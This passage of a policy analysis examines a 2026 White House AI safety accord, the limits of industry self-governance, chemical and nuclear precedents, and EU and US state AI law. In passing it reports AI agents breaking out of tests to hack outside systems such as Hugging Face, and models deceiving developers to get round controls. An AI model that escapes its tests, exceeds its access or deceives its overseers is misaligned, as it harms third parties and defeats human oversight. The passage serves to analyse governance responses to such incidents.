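| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment in training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum is |
| Internal checking team | To have a team make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can halt a test or a release |
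| External auditor | To have an outside body assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | What the auditor may see, and when it has to finish |
| Independent board committee | To have directors receive the reports of the teams and auditors and see that problems get fixed | Meeting by 31 January 2027 | What happens if management disagrees |

The last deadline is less firm than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" hold the committee meeting by then.

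*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the six companies had adopted several of the accord's practices before signing, and that such controls do not always work, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The external audit is probably the largest addition. Outsiders such as METR and AISI have examined particular models and incidents, which is a narrower task than checking whether a company's whole system of controls works.

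### What the Accord lacks

The four layers closely resemble the way a listed company controls its accounts. Its finance staff keep the books, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits them, and a board committee hears from all three. Executives know this arrangement well and can set it up quickly, which may be why six companies that disagree about the dangers of AI could all sign.

In finance, though, the arrangement rests on law. American companies must follow accounting standards they did not write and publish audited accounts every year. A regulator inspects the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The Accord copies the organisational roles but none of these legal requirements.

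The lack of an independent standard may matter most. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer with lax controls could therefore pass its audit if they work as designed.

A common standard would narrow this gap, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to write one. They could build on a framework for AI safety audits that a startup called AIUC released in 2025. Deutscher reports that several AI companies and more than 250 executives from large American firms contributed to it. The industry would again be writing its own rules, but a company cannot bend a standard as easily when its competitors also use it.

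The deadlines leave other gaps. Each company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. TechSpot found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks its commitments. Companies also appear free to pick their own evaluators and keep the findings private, in which case the public would learn only that an audit had taken place.

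Nobody outside the company can stop a release. The auditor reports to the board committee, which must ensure that problems get fixed, but the Accord doesn't require the company to delay a release until they are. It also has no capability thresholds and no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. A developer could learn from its auditor that an important control had failed, release the model anyway, and repair the control afterwards without breaking any of the four commitments.

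The Accord could still have made a difference in July, because a team whose only job was to check the monitoring might have connected the scattered warning signs at OpenAI before the break-in.

Adding another team would help less if the problem lay with the people it reports to. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee addresses this problem because bad news can reach it without going through the executives. Its power to act on that news depends on the company. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so directors there can inform him but would struggle to overrule him.

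### How people read the Accord

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". "Morally binding" is accurate, since a voluntary commitment has moral force but no legal force of its own. The comparison to a constitution is harder to defend, because a constitution gives courts and legislatures power over the people it binds, and the Accord gives nobody such power.

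The White House's attitude has changed more since 2023 than the pledges have. Biden's officials presented voluntary commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Yet the signatories, including Trump, also agreed that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This commits nobody to a law, but it could make it awkward for the companies to tell Congress that a rule is unworkable after they have promised to follow it and, presumably, followed it for a year or two.

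David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The signatories did accept one kind of responsibility, a duty, when they wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They also became a little more answerable, mainly to their own boards and informally to the task force. But they accepted no new liability, so a victim of the next break-in would find it no easier to recover the cost.

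Pichai called the occasion "historic and consequential", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Zuckerberg and Amodei more modestly called the Accord "a start". Zuckerberg described it as "an accord that the whole industry could come to" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The need for all six to agree probably weakened the terms, since they could be no tougher than the most reluctant signatory would accept. Basu describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development. The Accord does not address the speed of development, so it falls far short of what he advocates.

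In a commentary summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), *Newsweek* argued that morality is a poor way to regulate AI because AI cannot conceive of it and few people associate it with corporate boardrooms. The point about AI is irrelevant because companies' promises bind executives, not models. The point about boardrooms has more merit, since a promise that can be broken without consequence restrains only those who would have behaved well anyway.

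A company that broke this commitment would face consequences, though perhaps not enough to deter it. Employees and customers might leave, and Congress might lose patience. Ordinary law also applies to some broken promises. A company that told its customers an independent auditor was checking its models, when it had not hired one, could face a claim for deception. The December deadlines make a failure to hire an auditor easier to spot, because from 1 January 2027 anyone can ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name. Poor work by the auditor would be much harder to detect as long as the companies can keep the findings private.

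## The argument that self-governance is not enough

Under the White House Accord, as under the companies' own safety frameworks, nobody outside a company can stop it from releasing a model. Critics think this arrangement would fail even if every executive were honest and careful. Their argument has four premises:

1. A developer bears only part of the harm it risks.
2. Outsiders cannot see most of what a developer knows about its models.
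3. A developer can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.
4. A promise does not bind developers who never made it.

The critics conclude that self-governance alone exposes the public to more danger than the public would choose to accept. Developers have a reason to take too much risk because much of the harm would fall on others. Some developers also keep secrets, withdraw their promises or never sign any, which makes the problem hard to correct without outside pressure.

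### Who pays for a disaster

An *externality* is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. Suppose a company would earn $2 billion by releasing a model, and the release carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The company is worth $100 billion and can lose no more than that, so at least $400 billion of the harm would fall on other people without compensation from the company.

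| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected loss | 1% of $100 billion = $1 billion | 1% of $500 billion = $5 billion |
| Expected net result | Gain of $1 billion | Loss of $3 billion |

The company profits, on average, from a release that society would be better off without. It would go ahead at any risk below 2%, but the release is worthwhile for society only if the risk is below 0.4%. The company would also spend too little on safety. A safeguard that halved the risk would save society an expected $2.5 billion but the company only $0.5 billion, so the company would lose money by paying $1 billion for it.

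The figures are invented, and they leave out any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay. If customers gained another $4 billion, the release would be good for society despite the danger. The example still shows why a company's willingness to take a risk is poor evidence that the risk is acceptable. It does not prove that companies release too many models, because a company overlooks some of the good it does as well as some of the harm.

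A reckless company would ruin its reputation, as defenders of self-governance point out, but it cannot lose more than its whole value this way, and the $100 billion already includes that loss. Customers also react to disasters more than to risks. A company that made ten such releases would have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster in all of them, and it would look just like a careful company until a disaster happened.

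Courts can make a company pay for harm, but only up to what it owns, and often many years later. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recounts the aftermath of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. A jury set punitive damages at $5 billion, but the Supreme Court limited them to $507.5 million in 2008. Exxon also spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up and overhauled its safety system within three years. Liability can therefore change how a company behaves, at least when the company is rich enough to survive the cost.

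Insurance is a better answer. If the company in the example had to buy insurance for the $400 billion it could not pay, a fair premium would be 1% of that, or $4 billion. Its expected gain of $1 billion would become an expected loss of $3 billion, the same as society's, and it would have to make the model safer before it could expect to profit from a release. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's work.

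But no company would buy this cover voluntarily, since it would be paying $4 billion to protect people it would otherwise never have to compensate. The nuclear industry has such insurance because of the US Price-Anderson Act. Reddy, who writes about insurance for AI, describes how the act made reactor operators buy as much private insurance as they could get and pay towards a major accident at anyone else's plant. Every operator then had a financial stake in the safety of the others. The act also limits operators' total liability, so the public still bears the worst losses. Insurers would also find it hard to price cover for AI because they lack records of its failures.

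### What outsiders can see

Customers, courts and insurers can pressure a company only if they know what it is doing. Developers reply that they already publish a great deal, including long reports on each new model. Their publications on the 2023 White House pledges show how much an outsider can learn from such material.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting disloyal insiders, and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

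The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where most companies scored zero. The average for that area is 17% in one place in the paper and 23% in another, apparently because the data company Palantir has full marks in one count and none in the other. Among the areas the researchers singled out, the next lowest was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

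The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, overstates how well companies did, because those that make no such content passed automatically. The eight that do make it averaged 84%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has a good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that outsiders cannot check the commitments than that companies ignored them.

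Eight of the companies had published their own accounts of what they had done, and some claimed more than the researchers would grant. Salesforce claimed credit for paying people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the payments covered its AI systems. Meta said it had met the pledge to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Meta's reading is not unreasonable, because the pledge did not define what counted as sharing. Such loose wording lets each company decide for itself whether it has kept its pledge.

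The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Membership may not explain the gap, because the members are also large developers with plenty of staff to write reports. The researchers suspect that the earliest signatories were already closer to doing what they promised. These scores cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledges.

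### Grades for the developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct and is not limited to a single set of promises. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

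| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The industry was weakest in "existential safety", which covers a company's plans and research for keeping very advanced AI from escaping human control or causing a catastrophe for humanity. The experts had more practical complaints about the companies' frameworks, some of which lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. They could not tell, for instance, which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

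A company could fairly object to parts of the index. One indicator records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised, and another records whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. The experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai dispute the American allegations of military ties that the index mentions. The exact ranking deserves little weight, but anyone can confirm by reading the frameworks that they lack measurable thresholds.

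### Promises withdrawn and promises never made

Anthropic was not alone in giving up its commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting alternative.

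The companies' best reply is that safety rules need to change quickly. Developers wrote their first frameworks in 2023 for much weaker models, and a company that finds a test useless should not have to wait for a legislature before dropping it. Laws and orders are not permanent either. President Biden's order on AI lasted little more than a year, while the pledges companies had made to his White House stayed formally in place.

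This is a good defence of a company's freedom to revise how it tests a model, but a weaker one of its freedom to revise how much danger it will accept, because the company is most tempted to raise that limit when a finished model has just exceeded it. A government that repeals a rule at least has to do it in public and answer to voters, and it has no product waiting for release.

Some developers have made no comparable promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither the Seoul commitments of 2024 nor the Accord. xAI signed both but, according to Lawfare, is the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum. Signing also does not guarantee compliance. According to the institute, by June 2026 Z.ai still had not published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

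The most dangerous abilities appear first in the leading developers' models, so this gap matters little if those developers keep their promises, but only for the few months it takes others to catch up. National law has a similar gap. An American statute can bind xAI whether or not it signs anything, but it is hard to enforce against a Chinese developer that publishes its weights from China.

### What happened in the chemical industry

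Chemical companies tried self-governance long before AI developers did, and left much better data. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole industry, including companies that had nothing to do with the accident. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's American trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

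The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. It specified what kinds of procedures companies should have, but not how far they should cut their pollution. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but had never done so by the time two business scholars, Andrew King and Michael Lenox, examined the programme.

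*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using the reports of toxic emissions that American law requires from factories. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then estimated how much each plant would normally emit given its size and line of business, and measured how far its reported emissions were above or below that.

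Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies, so King and Lenox are cautious about saying that the programme did harm. They are more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half in those years. A trade association can therefore truthfully report great progress by its members without showing that its programme caused any of it.

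King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could no longer tell clean companies from dirty ones, because both were members. A company with a poor record had the most to gain from joining and could do so with little effort. They also point out that the companies had joined forces to protect their shared reputation, which an association can do by improving public opinion of the industry without improving the industry's conduct.

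The programme looks better when judged by accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. In their main estimate, membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A second method gave a reduction of only about two-thirds of an accident per 100 plants.

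These results may be more compatible than they appear. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. Members may therefore have taken the advice that saved them money and neglected the advice that mainly helped their neighbours. Neither study tested this explanation, but the pattern is what one would expect from the worked example.

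The industry responded to critics' findings by saying that it was changing the programme. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a Responsible Care vice president said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party checks. From 2005, members had to have an outside body certify their systems.

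The certificates seem to have achieved little. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents over the same period.

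This should worry supporters of the Accord, which relies heavily on external auditors. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, still reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities.

### Why the nuclear operators did better

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects their plants. The best-known account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* by the political scientist Joseph Rees, argues that it transformed the industry's safety practices. The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at any one plant could have put every operator out of business.

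Unlike the chemical companies' self-assessments, INPO's inspections bring about 20 people to each site for two weeks, normally every two years. The team spends several more weeks preparing and writing up the results. Some members are permanent inspectors and others are on loan from rival plants, though never from the company under inspection. INPO matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire people who have run reactors.

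It then gives each plant a grade from 1 to 5. Once a year, INPO's president reads the grades aloud to all the operators' chief executives in a private room, and the head of any plant graded 4 has to explain the grade on the spot. A plant graded 5 is shut down. The operators' mutual insurance company also sees the grades and charges more for badly run plants.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested INPO's power. From December 1984, inspectors reported serious problems there, including operators asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO called it seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

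INPO had known about Peach Bottom in great detail, but the NRC had the power to close the plant. King and Lenox borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It rarely had to intervene to keep operators aware of it. The NRC also ran its own inspections, met INPO four times a year, and heard from INPO about serious problems at particular plants. A chemical company that ignored Responsible Care was still subject to environmental law, but no regulator stood ready to enforce the programme itself.

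Other conditions helped INPO. James Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run it, gave a talk subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, pointed out that electricity companies served separate regions and competed little, used nearly the same technology, and had no secrets to protect from one another. This let them lend each other inspectors. Even so, he called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

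The evidence for INPO's success is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Rees drew on more than one hundred interviews, which are better for learning how an institution works than for measuring its effect. Since every operator joined, nobody can compare members with non-members. Emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure fell sharply over the following decades, but the NRC, new equipment and experience must account for some of that. The record supports little more than the oil spill commission's conclusion that INPO "does appear to have helped".

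Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few and share a reputation that one company's disaster could destroy. In other respects they are closer to the chemical companies, or even less suited to self-governance. They compete fiercely, guard their methods, and are unlikely to welcome a two-week visit from a team of rivals' engineers. American developers also do not need an operating licence that a regulator could suspend, although the US government has at times held up a release by other means.

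INPO may also soon have trouble getting new companies to join. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Several of the others said it was too early, or that they might join later. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, partly because it thinks the industry's own safety culture is strong. That reasoning will not apply to new companies that stay outside INPO.

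### Can regulators do any better?

The arguments so far show weaknesses in self-governance, but a regulator can fail too. Officials may know less than the companies, take years to write a rule, or end up serving the industry they supervise. Defenders of self-governance therefore say that it should be compared with the regulator a country would really get.

The argument from expertise is strong, and the example of INPO supports it. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry bodies can use AI companies' knowledge to improve safety. Gunningham et al. go further, arguing that regulatory theorists have dismissed self-regulation too early. But none of this requires the industry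 to have final authority, and in both nuclear power and aviation a public authority backs the industry's experts.

The fear of regulatory capture is also well founded. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of favoring the industry and of leaving some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years. The threat of NRC intervention that backed the nuclear industry's self-regulation may therefore have been fairly weak.

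But industry influence can also weaken the rules that companies write for themselves. In offshore drilling, the American Petroleum Institute wrote technical standards while serving as the oil industry's chief lobbyist. Industry insiders told the oil spill commission that the institute's safety standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level nearly every company could meet. The government then adopted many of these standards as its own regulations, so an already weak public authority took on the faults of self-governance too.

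Regulators are sometimes slow for the same reason. From the early 2000s, the American Petroleum Institute resisted a rule requiring every offshore operator to have a complete safety management system. The US government issued the rule only after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, almost two decades after Britain adopted a similar one.

The commission reported that between 2004 and 2009, workers on offshore rigs died more than four times as often, per hour worked, in American waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both places. Differences in weather, equipment or record-keeping could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The companies evidently knew how to work more safely, and did so where the authorities and local practice required it.

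Finance shows what can happen when officials leave oversight to companies. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. After Bear Stearns and others misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices, the commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

A bad regulator could still leave the public worse off than no regulator. In the worked example, an official who stopped the dangerous release would save society an expected $3 billion. If the official also blocked two harmless releases worth $2 billion each, the public would lose more than it gained. The argument against self-governance therefore justifies outside force for particular tasks, but anyone who proposes a rule still has to show that it is a good one.

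### Which tasks companies can keep

Companies can be trusted with a safety task when they would suffer most of the damage from doing it badly, or when outsiders can easily check the result. They have reason to protect their computers from theft and to fix faults that drive customers away. They can also do work that requires speed and detailed knowledge of their systems, such as designing tests, monitoring models in use and shutting one down in an emergency. An industry body can spread good methods and draft technical standards, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does, provided that someone else can reject standards that are too weak.

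Outside force is necessary for six things that a company has little reason to do, or no power to do:

- setting the limit on risks to people who have not agreed to bear them
- guaranteeing that auditors see what they need to see
- making companies report incidents that embarrass them
- stopping a test or a release when the company refuses to
- applying the same minimum to developers that have signed nothing
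- making sure that there is money to compensate victims

Insurers and courts can supply part of this force if the law gives them the means, so it does not all have to come from one large agency. Lawfare proposes a body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, in which the industry writes and enforces binding rules under government supervision. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the White House has been considering a plan on the same model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an advocacy group, would instead have the regulator set the standards, after looking at what the best companies do, and never lower them.

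## Public authority: how governments bind companies

Governments already supply some of this outside force. European officials can order a model off the market, California makes developers report certain accidents, and Chinese officials vet chatbots before the public may use them. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, three days after the company released one of them. But legislators wrote most of these rules before any AI agent had broken out of a test, and the attack on Hugging Face exposed several gaps in the rules.

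### Europe's rules for the largest models

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act regulates *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks. Every company that supplies one in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models by name. California's threshold is ten times higher, so GPT-5 probably falls in Europe's stricter class but outside California's law.

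Article 55 of the Act requires companies with systemic-risk models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers to write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each new model. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death.

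According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company may comply by other adequate means, so Meta has to make its own case that it meets those duties.

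Signatories still decide which risks are acceptable, much as they do under their own frameworks. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can reject their decisions.

The office gained that power on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office prefers to start with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". It has reason to be selective, since its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

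So far, the AI Office's only known enforcement has been to request information from companies. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked companies with systemic-risk models extra questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the letters to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler represents model developers in the EU and saw the process directly.

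### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Hugging Face attack happened three weeks before the office could compel anyone to act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) recounts that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

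OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use but did not name the recipients.

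The companies may have a good legal defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the research prototype behind most of the damage in July was never meant for sale. But Article 55 obliges companies to assess systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which would mean little if the Act ignored everything that happens before release.

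One way to reconcile the two provisions is to apply the duty to the development of models that reach the market and exempt pure prototypes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, had a commercial version and would then be easier to bring under the Act. But a company could then keep its most dangerous model outside the Act by never selling it. A recall would be no use against such a model either. No court has yet ruled on the question.

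Google also reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The gap therefore matters for at least three of the leading developers.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and report publicly on catastrophic risks before releasing a new model. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

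According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the law gives a developer 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also bars developers from silencing employees who have good reason to report a danger, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

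California's *SB 53* requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. European law does not clearly go this far. The July tests were this kind of internal use.

Yet California might not have required a report of the July attack itself. Legislators lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the law as enacted, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents might fit that description, but the company's lawyers could argue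 that they do not.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version, signed in December 2025, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. Legislators then brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the law now defines a large developer as one with over $500 million in revenue, and that the maximum fines have fallen by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

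New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A new office in the state's financial regulator will run the scheme. IRMI notes that victims cannot sue under the act, so it will take effect against a company only if officials choose to enforce it.

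The fines in both states are small for companies of this size. Since the main duties start at $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, Europe's maximum would be $300 million. A state can combine penalties for several violations, and a lawsuit by an attorney general brings bad publicity. But a company deciding purely on cost might still prefer the fine to a month's delay.

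Neither state lets officials stop a release or sets a limit on risk, so a developer with a lenient framework can still comply. The states mainly add to self-governance by requiring developers to disclose information and penalizing them for hiding it.

### Washington against the states

The Trump administration wants a single national rule instead. Its allies in Congress first proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed in letters to congressional leaders. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold states' federal broadband money, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* recounts. Only Congress or a court can cancel a state statute, so the executive order cannot do so by itself.

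In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would override state AI laws. *Nobody is governing AI* (Snow, 2026) reports that states largely ignored the request. A White House letter effectively killed a Utah bill that would have made AI companies publish safety plans, though its Republican sponsor intends to reintroduce it. So far the pressure has worked better against bills than against enacted laws. California's statute is in force, and New York's is about to take effect.

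OpenAI has proposed a compromise, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the California and New York laws, along with an Illinois bill, into federal law and stop the states from making their own. A developer that already complies in California would have little new work and avoid a different rule in every state. The public would gain the same minimum protections everywhere, but the states, which have written nearly all American AI safety law, could no longer raise that minimum.

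Congress had several bills before it by autumn 2026 but had passed none. One, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

The federal government's testing centre, CAISI, cannot compel a developer to do anything. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. OpenAI would like CAISI to become the government's main evaluator, but when the White House set up a new testing scheme in June 2026, it gave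 the central role to an intelligence agency.

### The June order and the two withdrawn models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

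Developers of these models could then let the government examine them for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers and the government would choose these partners together. The order calls this framework voluntary and states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

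Ten days later the government took a model off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on 9 June. Two days after that, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get past the model's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and develops its own models, and the administration had asked for its view. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. When that failed, the Commerce Department sent a letter on 12 June.

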